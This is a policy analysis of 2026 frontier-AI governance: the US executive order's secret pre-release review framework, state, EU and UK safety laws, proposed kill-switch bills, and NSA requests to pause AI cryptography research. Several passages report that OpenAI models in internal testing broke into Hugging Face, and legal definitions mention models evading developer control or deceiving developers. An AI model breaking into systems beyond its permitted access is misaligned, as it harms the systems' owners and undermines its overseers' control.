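Section 2 of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) deals mostly with repairing computer systems. It orders the creation of a clearinghouse where agencies, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can find software flaws and coordinate patches. The White House launched the clearinghouse in July as GOLD EAGLE. Section 3 deals with new models.

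Clause 3(a) gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to develop a classified test of models' cyber capabilities, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides which models qualify, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser and others. Only cyber capability counts, so a model that was poor at hacking would not be covered even if it could help someone design a pathogen. The order does not mention CAISI and gives NIST only a consulting role.

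The law firm Jenner & Block, in *New AI Executive Order*, suggests that the benchmark could be a move away from the compute thresholds in earlier federal rules. A direct test of capability avoids the problem that the outbound investment rule had with DeepSeek's V3, a strong model trained with relatively little computing power. But a developer cannot calculate its score on a secret test, whereas it can estimate its training compute before it starts training. Officials are to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

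Clause 3(b) describes the framework. A developer can do three things under it:

- ask the government whether a model under development is covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners"
- work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure.

The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. If a developer hands over a model on 1 March, the government could test it until 31 March, and then a group of banks, utilities and software makers could start using it to find their own weaknesses. The order does not limit how long the public waits after that. Press accounts, including O'Brien's, often describe the 30 days as ending at public release, which makes the possible delay sound shorter than it is.

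The same clause subjects the government's access to rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. Jenner & Block considers these rules critical for developers who want to stop their models from spreading further, for instance through public disclosure requests. A copy stolen from a government server would be just as useful to a rival state as one stolen from the developer.

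Under clause 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The clause does not rule out such a requirement under other law, because it applies only to section 3, and section 5 preserves every power that departments already have by law. The Commerce Department did not breach the clause when it restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 ten days later, because it used export law. A developer could not have sued over a breach in any case, because under section 5 the order creates no rights enforceable in court.

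### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to release its GPT-5.6 models to everyone on 26 June but instead gave them to about 20 partners, according to *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview* (Constantin, 2026). The company had shown officials its plans and the models' capabilities beforehand, and said it was limiting the launch "at their request". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" in a public post. Fable 5 was still offline, so the public could use neither company's newest model in the last days of June.

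OpenAI's announcement said only that it had told the government which partners were participating. Altman reportedly told staff in a message that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", which would give officials a veto over access. *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026) takes the quotation from The Information.

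Reports emerged on 8 July that the Commerce Department had cleared OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models for wide release, according to Stan (2026) in *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout*. The public had waited about 12 days. OpenAI accepted the delay but opposed making government previews a permanent requirement, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Rollout To Trusted Partners Following US Government Request*.

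All this happened before the agencies had written the framework, which was due by 1 August. OpenAI was therefore following an unwritten procedure in June.

### The framework of August 2026

A White House official said on 3 August that the framework was finished, and staff went through it with the industry the next day. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia attended, and the companies there agreed to the arrangement, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026). They had seen an earlier draft and sent back changes, but they could not scan or photograph the final text at the meeting. Some have since had to rely on their memory of it, according to *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (Axios, 2026).

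The White House decided not to publish it. The official told Axios that the White House would not "broadcast" everything that happened to be unclassified. What outsiders know therefore comes mainly from unnamed people who attended or heard about the meetings. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) gives the fullest account:

- A covered model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. The framework does not clearly define the last two terms.
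- Open models are outside it, and the text says that nothing in it should be read as restricting them once they have been released.
- During the government's 30 days, the model sits in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it, and employees have limited access.
- Officials from several agencies carry out the review, with no single office in charge.

Axios does not specify whose employees would have limited access, but Nolan takes it to mean the developer's own staff. If so, the framework would restrict a company's internal use of an unreleased model for a month, a larger concession than letting officials test it. But officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to launch as possible, and by then a developer's staff and automated agents may have been using the model for weeks. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July were still in internal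 testing, so a review just before launch would probably have come too late to prevent the break-in.

The exclusion of open models is the oddest part, because nobody can recall published weights, so a review before release is worth more for an open model than for a closed one. Officials may have reasoned that the open models that worry them most are Chinese, though this does not explain leaving out American ones. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", since Chinese laboratories have no reason to seek the US government's goodwill. The administration told companies at the August meeting that it was considering whether to include open-weight models, according to Mitchell (2026) in *SCOOP*.

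### What the lawsuit has revealed

Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government, asked four agencies for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and sued them on 1 September. Its *Complaint* (2026) says that it wants the framework's text, the terms of participation, the participants' names and the way officials choose trusted partners, but not the classified benchmark or thresholds. Eight days after the lawsuit, more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right wrote to the President asking him to publish the framework. Their *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), which Americans for Responsible Innovation helped to lead, concedes that there may be legitimate reasons to withhold some portions.

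The government refused on 30 October. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that it had reached an agreement with the group in September over the request. But it had to list what it was withholding, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the list. There are 30 records, totalling 60 pages:

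| Record | Length | Date |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 pages | 31 July |
| Draft executive order on AI security, with discussion of legal authorities | 7 pages | 24 May |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have a covered model before release | 46 pages | 25 June to 17 September |

At seven pages, the framework is short for a document that governs the release of the world's most capable models. Its brevity is consistent with a complaint from one source, who told Axios in September that the definition of a covered model amounted to "you know what I mean". The government withheld the framework partly under an exemption for national security secrets, which is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August that implied it was unclassified.

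Protect Democracy had also asked for records showing the legal authority for the framework, and the government pointed to the draft order from May. The government lawyers' discussion in that draft may cite a statute, but the public cannot check. The signed order cites only the Constitution and the laws of the United States in general.

The 28 messages are the most informative item because they show that officials were still clearing partners almost seven weeks after the date on the framework. The handling of GPT-5.6 was therefore not a one-time improvisation. The government says it is protecting the companies' confidential customer lists, which is a reasonable ground for removing names, but it does not explain why the method of choosing the customers must also stay secret.

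### Is this licensing?

Dean Ball, the former Trump adviser who had criticised the June export order, called the White House's handling of Mythos "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime", quoted in Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. Others have since applied the idea to the whole system. They say developers behave as though they needed permission because they have seen what can happen to a company that falls out with the government. They do not claim that the law requires a licence, and Just Security argues that courts would quickly stop a mandatory permit scheme that had no plausible basis in statute.

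*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the administration's actions together create a licensing system, though it concedes that no single one does. The Commerce Department shut off Anthropic's models on 12 June. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited its own launch at officials' request and opened the models to everyone only after the administration approved.

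The sequence fits that account but does not prove fear was the reason. OpenAI had let the government test its models since 2024, long before any company had lost a product. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview in April without being ordered to, saying defenders needed time, so a developer may accept a staggered release because it agrees with the reason for it. But OpenAI clearly disliked this staggered release, and Altman's message to staff describes officials making decisions about individual customers.

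A comparison with ordinary licensing shows where the label fits.

| In an ordinary licensing system | For leading closed models in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Selling without a licence is illegal | No law forbids release, but Commerce can impose export controls without notice |
| Officials decide who may have the product | They approved GPT-5.6's first customers, by Altman's account |
| Applicants can read the criteria | The benchmark is classified and the framework is unpublished |
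| A refused applicant can appeal | The order provides no appeal |
| A licence protects its holder | Anthropic says officials had approved Fable 5's release; Commerce restricted it three days after launch |

Since June, the government has had much of the power of a licensing authority over OpenAI and Anthropic, while the companies have had few of the protections that a licence normally brings. The comparison with licensing fits other developers poorly, because many with less advanced systems will probably never hear from the NSA, and developers that publish their models' weights are outside the framework.

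There is no public example of a developer declining to take part and releasing a covered model anyway, which would be a clearer test of whether participation is voluntary in practice. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, taking part may prove close to mandatory because companies that stay out risk national security scrutiny and damage to their reputation.

### Objections from left, right and smaller companies

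Critics on the left worry most about favouritism. The Center for American Progress imagines officials secretly naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leaving out its Democratic counterpart, or delaying one company's model while letting through one from a competitor in which the President's family has invested. There is no evidence that either has happened, but the Center's concern is that outsiders would have no way to find out. It accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to provide a temporary power to impose such restrictions, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override.

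The main complaint on the right is that the rules are arbitrary. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day GPT-5.6 launched, objects that nobody, including the administration, knows what a company must do to get approval. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market research group, told Nolan that the result looked likely to be "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than President Biden's approach, which President Trump had repealed for hindering innovation.

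Some smaller developers fear that buyers will treat a reviewed model as "government-approved" and avoid the rest. Companies that work with open weights do not know whether they could submit a model. But being left out spares them a month's delay while they try to catch up with the leaders. The framework could therefore help or hurt them, depending on how customers react.

Access to other companies' models is probably a more serious problem for small firms. A trusted partner can use a new model to find and repair flaws in its own software before attackers gain access to the model. Protect Democracy points out that independent and open-source developers seem to have no way to become trusted partners, yet much of the world's software depends on code they maintain. Anthropic included such maintainers when it shared Mythos Preview in April, so an early-access scheme can include them.

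Another disagreement is over who should run the tests. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of a bill to give the job to a civilian-led body, told Nolan that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". CAISI is a civilian agency and has completed more than 40 evaluations. The NSA knows more about hacking and what foreign states can do, which is a good reason for it to write the cyber test but a weaker one for its director to decide which products the government reviews.

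### The case for voluntary testing

In section 1 of the order, the administration argues that the United States leads in AI partly because it refuses to burden developers with regulation, but that advanced models raise security questions that agencies and companies have to handle together. A voluntary scheme can start within weeks and change as models change. Binding rules would have to come from Congress, as NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) notes, and would take far longer.

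The burden so far also looks modest. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned in June that limits on release could slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals. GPT-5.6 was delayed by about 12 days, while the leading Chinese models were some months behind. Delays would have to be much longer, or apply to every minor update, to affect that lead. Twelve days of warning could be useful to a bank or hospital with unpatched software.

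Transformer argues that private companies should not decide alone how to deploy capabilities that affect national security, but calls the White House's improvised approach a very poor way to involve the government.

These arguments support early testing much better than they support secrecy. Publishing the benchmark could let a developer train a model to score just below the threshold, and attackers would learn from a list of trusted partners which companies had the newest models. Neither risk comes from publishing the rules on how to submit a model, who reviews it, how long reviewers have and how a company can contest the result. Critics have mostly asked for those rules, and the government could publish them without revealing anything it has said it needs to protect.

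## Legal duties of AI developers in US states, the European Union and the United Kingdom

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws requiring AI developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks and to report accidents, but Congress has not. The European Union has a broader law with much larger fines. Developers can read these laws, but not the White House framework, before they train a model.

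### Three similar state laws

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow on 1 January 2027. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the three laws' definitions, duties and enforcement as nearly identical. The laws cover "frontier developers", which have trained or begun training a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of the duties fall on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

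| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Published safety framework** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Deadline for reporting an incident** | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| **Deadline if people are in imminent danger** | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| **Who receives the report** | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
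| **Independent audit** | No | No | Yearly, from 2028 |
| **Maximum fine** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

New York's text shows how these laws work. Under the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a large developer must publish a framework explaining how it identifies and reduces catastrophic risk and how it protects unreleased model weights from theft. A catastrophic risk is one of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

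- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or what would be a serious crime if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The company writes its own framework, but the state can fine the company for not following it. When the company releases a model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments. It must also send the state a confidential summary of the risks from its internal use of models, normally every three months.

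New York cannot delay the release of an AI model under its RAISE Act. The version that legislators passed in 2025 barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amended act has no such ban. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment also cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds the same pattern across the states, with the strictest bills failing and more modest ones that mirrored industry practice becoming law.

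New York requires large developers to file a statement before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state. A privately held company must name everyone who owns 5% or more of it. The requirement is closer to registration than to licensing, because the act sets no safety test for filing. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or about $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of even the smallest covered company's revenue.

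Under New York's definition of a reportable incident, a developer has to report the theft of its model's weights only if the theft results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service quietly copied a model, the developer would probably have no duty to tell the state. Loss of control over a model is also reportable only if it results in death or bodily injury. The July incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face would have been reportable only if it had injured someone, caused catastrophic harm, or involved the models deceiving OpenAI in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk.

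California gives employees more help in exposing such problems. According to Wilson Sonsini, employees can themselves sue an employer that retaliates against them for reporting a danger.

Illinois is the first state to require an outside audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The auditor must be independent and have access to all necessary materials (DLA Piper, 2026). The developer publishes a summary and a redacted report within 30 days, according to a guide from the technology distributor Carahsoft. But the auditor mainly checks whether the developer follows its own framework, so a developer with undemanding standards could pass easily.

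### The European Union's rules for the largest models

The EU AI Act sets its threshold ten times lower. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The act presumes that a model meets this test if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, including any training after the main run.

A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the computing threshold, or of learning that it will. Since companies plan large training runs in advance, the Commission can learn of a model before it has been trained. The developer can argue that its model is not dangerous despite the computing power used to train it, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold.

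Article 55 then requires the developer to:

- evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- report serious incidents without undue delay
- protect the model and the equipment it runs on against theft and cyberattack.

An EU code of practice from July 2025, which developers can follow to show that they comply, sets deadlines for the requirement to report incidents "without undue delay". A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights. A theft of weights that hurts no one would be reportable in the EU, even though it falls outside New York's definition.

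These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself and ask for access to the source code. It can also require a developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw it from the EU market. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

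The act does not apply to AI systems that are exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it still covers a model that a company sells to both an army and the public.

The Commission also examines many of the same dangers as security agencies, such as hacking ability and help with biological weapons. A developer may therefore have to describe to the Commission the capabilities that the US National Security Agency measures with a classified test, although it presumably could not share its score. From January 2028, a finding of systemic risk will also bring a developer within the EU's common list for investment screening, so a label meant for product safety will affect who can buy the company.

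### Testing by agreement in the United Kingdom

Britain's AI Security Institute has no statutory right to examine a model. It relies on voluntary agreements, so a developer could refuse access and still release its model. The leading companies cooperate, sometimes closely. The institute tested OpenAI's two Astra models with their cyber safeguards switched off, which almost certainly required OpenAI's help. In return, developers get free testing by specialists who can draw on the knowledge of British security agencies.

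Besides models' hacking abilities, the institute tests whether they can help with chemical and biological weapons, whether they can act on their own in dangerous ways, and how easily users can get around their safeguards. It advises developers and publishes some results, but it does not approve releases. This arrangement works well when companies cooperate, but the institute has no statutory power over those that refuse and can only use publicity against them.

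The British government promised in 2024 to legislate for the most powerful AI models but has not introduced a bill. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham instead proposed an international "Manchester Compact", which Britain will promote as president of the G20 in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office says it would commit countries to human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. A parliamentary committee called for a bill in September, but Burnham wants to settle international principles first, Business Quarter reports.

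This order makes some sense, because most leading developers are American or Chinese and British law has limited influence over them. But the G20 includes both the United States and China, so agreement could take years. Britain could pass a short act giving the institute a right of access without any other country's consent.

### American bills to stop a model

Two bipartisan bills introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026 would give the US government an explicit power to shut down a model. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, lead the FRONTIER Act, which has four other sponsors, two from each party.

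Under the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk much as New York does, with cyber weapons added. The procedure would be as follows:

1. The Secretary issues a provisional order on a preliminary judgment. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent.
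2. Congress receives the order and its basis within three days.
3. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order. A decision is due within 30 days of the request.
4. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. To continue, the Secretary must issue a final order with written findings, which lasts 90 days and needs fresh findings for each renewal.
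5. The developer can challenge a final order in a federal court in Washington.

Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years.

Under these safeguards, Commerce would have had to give reasons for the June shutdown of Anthropic's models, and it would have struggled to find any that qualified. The bill's weapons test covers help that is not publicly available, and weaker public models could write the same demonstration code as Fable 5. But if the Secretary had issued an order anyway, Anthropic might have had to wait until 12 July for a decision, even if it had requested a hearing at once, whereas the actual shutdown ended on 30 June. The Secretary could choose the hearing officer, and the courts could review a provisional order by itself only on constitutional grounds.

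The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials might still be able to issue an export order on other grounds, such as a suspicion that a Chinese group had gained access to the model.

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the second bill, the AI Kill Switch Act. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), it would require developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems. The Homeland Security Secretary could order them to do so after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The response would have to match the severity of the incident, and developers would have to report incidents and preserve the evidence. Tom's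 Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* puts the maximum fine for defying a shutdown order at $20 million a day.

Accounts differ on what triggers the power. Lieu's office refers to systems that "can cause catastrophic harm", whereas Tom's Hardware says the power applies when a deployed model causes such harm. If the power is limited to deployed models, it might not cover the incident its sponsors cite, because the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were still in internal testing. The FRONTIER Act expressly covers internal use.

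An older Senate bill from Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would go further than either. Developers would have to submit their most powerful models to the Energy Department for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Legisletter's *S. 2938* reports that developers who didn't comply would be fined at least $1 million a day. The bill comes closest to ordinary licensing because it would affect every model above 10²⁶ operations, dangerous or not.

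None of the three has become law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed the FRONTIER Act as pending in committee in September. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that by mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor.

### What each system can demand

| | Documents | Access | Notice | Delay | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
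| **California, New York and Illinois** | Safety framework, release reports and summaries of internal risks | None for officials to the model itself; Illinois auditors can see necessary materials | Certain incidents | No | No |
| **European Union** | Technical records and risk assessments | Yes, including source code | Reaching the compute threshold; serious incidents | No approval needed, but the Commission can restrict availability | Yes, from the EU market |
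| **United Kingdom** | By agreement | By agreement | By agreement | No | No |
| **FRONTIER Act, if passed** | Safety framework, audits and assessments | Licensed assessors can see the largest developers' unredacted records | Incidents, including any theft of weights | By emergency order | By emergency order |

### Should federal law override the states?

The FRONTIER Act would also stop states from imposing their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic AI risks. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the state measures the bill targets.

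After Republicans tried to override state AI laws, including in November 2025, the White House issued an executive order threatening states with lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* notes that New York's was the first major state AI law to pass despite that order. The privacy group EPIC contends that no president or agency can erase state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC is right that a president cannot repeal a state statute by executive order, but the federal government can still ask a court to strike one down.

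Congress has the power to override state AI laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the Great American AI Act, a June draft by Obernolte and Trahan, proposed doing so for three years. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal safety framework yet proposed but "net-negative as written" because it would override so many state laws. The FRONTIER Act is narrower and would still let states protect children, regulate businesses that use AI and enforce general laws.

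A developer can satisfy nearly all of these three laws by meeting the strictest deadline and commissioning one audit, so the usual argument for a federal override, that companies should not have to follow 50 sets of rules, is fairly weak in their case. New York and Illinois also let officials accept compliance with equivalent federal rules on incident reports, and Illinois extends this to audits. OpenAI has endorsed the state approach as a route to a national standard and calls it "reverse federalism".

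A better argument for the federal bill is that it would require more of developers. They would have to report any theft of model weights, and the largest would need a government-licensed assessor to judge both whether their safety measures were adequate and whether they followed them. But the bill as introduced would override state rules as soon as it was enacted, while developers would have up to a year to publish a federal framework, so for some months neither set of rules might apply. The bill would also bar states from enforcing "new substantive obligations", and companies could end up in court over whether a law already in force counts as new.

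The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, two days after the New York and Illinois laws take effect, and any bill not passed by then lapses. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) sees a desire for stricter regulation among the incoming members. But the president, who prefers light regulation, could veto their bills.

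## Restrictions on research and publication

The frontier AI laws in California, New York, Illinois and the EU require developers to disclose more about their models. Governments can also restrict what researchers disclose. Their powers to do so are strong for government-funded work but much weaker for a private company's mathematics. In late 2026 the NSA, which breaks foreign codes and helps protect American ones, reportedly relied on requests rather than these powers.

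### Secrecy orders on patents

Patent applications normally become public after 18 months. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the US government can prevent this, even if it had no part in the invention:

1. Patent office staff screen applications and show sensitive ones to defence agencies.
2. If an agency head concludes that publication would harm national security, the patent office must order the inventor to keep the invention secret, and it withholds the patent.
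3. The order lasts up to a year, but the agency can renew it repeatedly.

An inventor who publishes despite a secrecy order can lose the right to a patent and go to prison for up to two years. About 6,000 of these orders were in force in the early 2020s, mostly on inventions that the government had helped pay for.

Inventors can claim compensation from the agency that requested the secrecy order. If they reject its offer, they can take up to 75% of what the agency considers fair and sue for more. But it is hard to prove what an invention would have earned if it had not been kept secret.

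In 1978 the NSA had a secrecy order placed on the patent application for an encryption device designed by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee. The government lifted the order within weeks, after academics protested. Such orders would rarely affect someone who finds a flaw in an encryption method, because that person usually has nothing to patent.

### Government-funded and fundamental research

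American officials can generally classify information only if the government owns it, controls it or had it produced. The main exception is nuclear weapon design information, which is secret under the Atomic Energy Act from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen worked it out. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) treat that act as a possible model for classifying AI research, but they think Congress would have to pass a new law.

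A directive that President Reagan issued in 1985 still sets the policy for other federally funded science. Under it, agencies should classify research that needs protection and leave the rest unrestricted as far as possible. Grant conditions therefore tend to concern who does the work. American applicants must disclose foreign funding, and people in certain foreign talent recruitment programmes cannot receive awards. Canada refuses federal grants for sensitive research, including AI and quantum science, if a researcher on the project is affiliated with a listed foreign military or state security institution.

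The export rules similarly exempt information and software from "fundamental research", meaning research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results people ordinarily publish and for which the researchers have accepted no secrecy restrictions. A professor can discuss an open project on qubit design with a Chinese student without a licence. Equipment is not exempt, so sending a controlled refrigerator to the student's old laboratory would still require a licence.

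Researchers can lose this exemption by signing a contract that lets a sponsor block publication. A company that keeps its results private never had the exemption. If its findings are on the control list, it may need a licence or an exception to share them with its foreign staff.

### The encryption dispute of the 1990s

In the early 1990s, the United States classed strong encryption software as a munition because officials wanted to be able to read foreign messages. Exporters needed a licence from the State Department, and posting a program on the internet could count as exporting it. In 1994 the engineer Philip Karn learned that he could freely export a book containing encryption source code but needed a licence to export a disk containing the same code.

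Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department told him he needed a licence to publish it, and in 1995 he sued. He argued that the requirement was a prior restraint. American courts are especially hostile to such rules, which stop speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards.

A federal district court agreed with him in 1996, and a Ninth Circuit appeals panel upheld the result two to one in May 1999. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to one another, much as mathematicians use equations, but it did not hold that all software is speech. The licensing scheme gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline for decisions and offered no proper court review.

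The ruling never became a binding precedent. The Ninth Circuit withdrew it that autumn to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules in January 2000, before the court could do so. In 2003, another judge dismissed what remained of the case after the government said it would not enforce the remaining rules against Bernstein's research. A different appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code, but it sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules were lawful.

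Because of the controls, American companies built deliberately weak encryption into products for export. In 2015, long after the controls were relaxed, researchers found that attackers could still trick many browsers and websites into using this weak encryption.

The precedent is an imperfect guide to policy. In the 1990s officials restricted a tool for protecting messages, whereas the NSA's recent concern is a way of breaking them, and publishing an attack can do harm that publishing a cipher does not. Still, both cases raise much the same constitutional problem.

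### HAWK and the weaknesses nobody has named

A digital signature shows who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, was a candidate to become a US standard, and experts had examined it for two years. On 28 July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack that effectively halved HAWK's key strength. Each extra bit of strength doubles an attacker's work, so cutting 128 bits to 64, for example, would divide that work by about 18 quintillion. Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found the attack in 60 hours, with usage costs of about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme on 29 July.

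HAWK was a public example of something the companies were discussing with officials in private. According to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken it but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. This alarmed the NSA, partly because China might steal the work.

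HAWK therefore helps explain the NSA's concern, but it probably did not directly cause the agency's public warning in December. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) cites the Financial Times, which attributes the warning to unpublished findings rather than to Anthropic's published papers. Two days before the warning, Anthropic had released one set of papers on a theoretical attack against newer, quantum-resistant standards. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that independent cryptographers said the attack was not practical.

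### What the NSA asked for

On 2 December the NSA and two other government offices announced that AI companies had disclosed unpublished findings that affect some encryption in current use. The officials said these "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). British officials also confirmed the discovery. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics (Anthropic, 2026). The companies had consulted the government on what to disclose and when, and they were withholding their methods.

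The evidence for a pause comes mainly from unnamed people. On 6 December, Reuters cited two sources who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request (republished by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026). Google's work had practically stopped in November, and one source said that Anthropic's had been on hold since October. If Anthropic did pause in October, either the pause did not cover all its work or it had finished its November papers before the pause began. The New York Times had reported that the NSA also wanted only a small team to do further work, in close coordination with the agency.

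The same two sources told Reuters that the NSA had sent the companies proposed rules that would require government security clearances for sensitive cryptography work and limit customers' ability to use commercial AI to find weaknesses in encryption. The agency was also considering a requirement that it see any significant code-breaking result first. Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be binding, who would enforce them or how widely they would apply.

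Anthropic and OpenAI have already adopted something like the limit on customers. Both said they were strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used encryption. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said publicly that the government was right to decide how such research happens and who sees it.

On 8 December the NSA responded that it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports", as quoted in The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026). It said its work with the companies was meant to protect them against foreign spies. But as DiMolfetta points out in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (2026), it did not say whether it had asked them to pause or narrow their cryptography research. The agency could ask for a halt in one field and still deny, without contradicting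 itself, that it is slowing technology in general, so the statement does little to rebut the reports.

### Could the government make the rules binding?

The existing powers are poorly suited to these proposals. A secrecy order requires a patent application. The government normally cannot classify work that a company funds and carries out itself, although a company could accept classification as part of an agreement with the NSA. One of Reuters' sources said that some non-American cryptographers might be barred from seeing their own work.

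Export law is a more promising route for the government because the control list includes tools for defeating encryption. The Commerce Department could try another "is informed" letter, like the one it sent Anthropic in June. But the export rules generally don't cover information that a company has already published without restriction, so the letter would have to arrive before publication, which would make it look very much like a prior restraint.

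Mark and Scher argue that ordering researchers not to publish would be a classic prior restraint, which the government can justify only by showing a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. A method for reading most of the world's bank traffic might meet that test, but the officials said there is no immediate and widespread threat, which would make the test harder to meet in this case. Courts might allow more control over a working attack program than over a paper explaining the mathematics, because the program can carry out the attack as well as express an idea.

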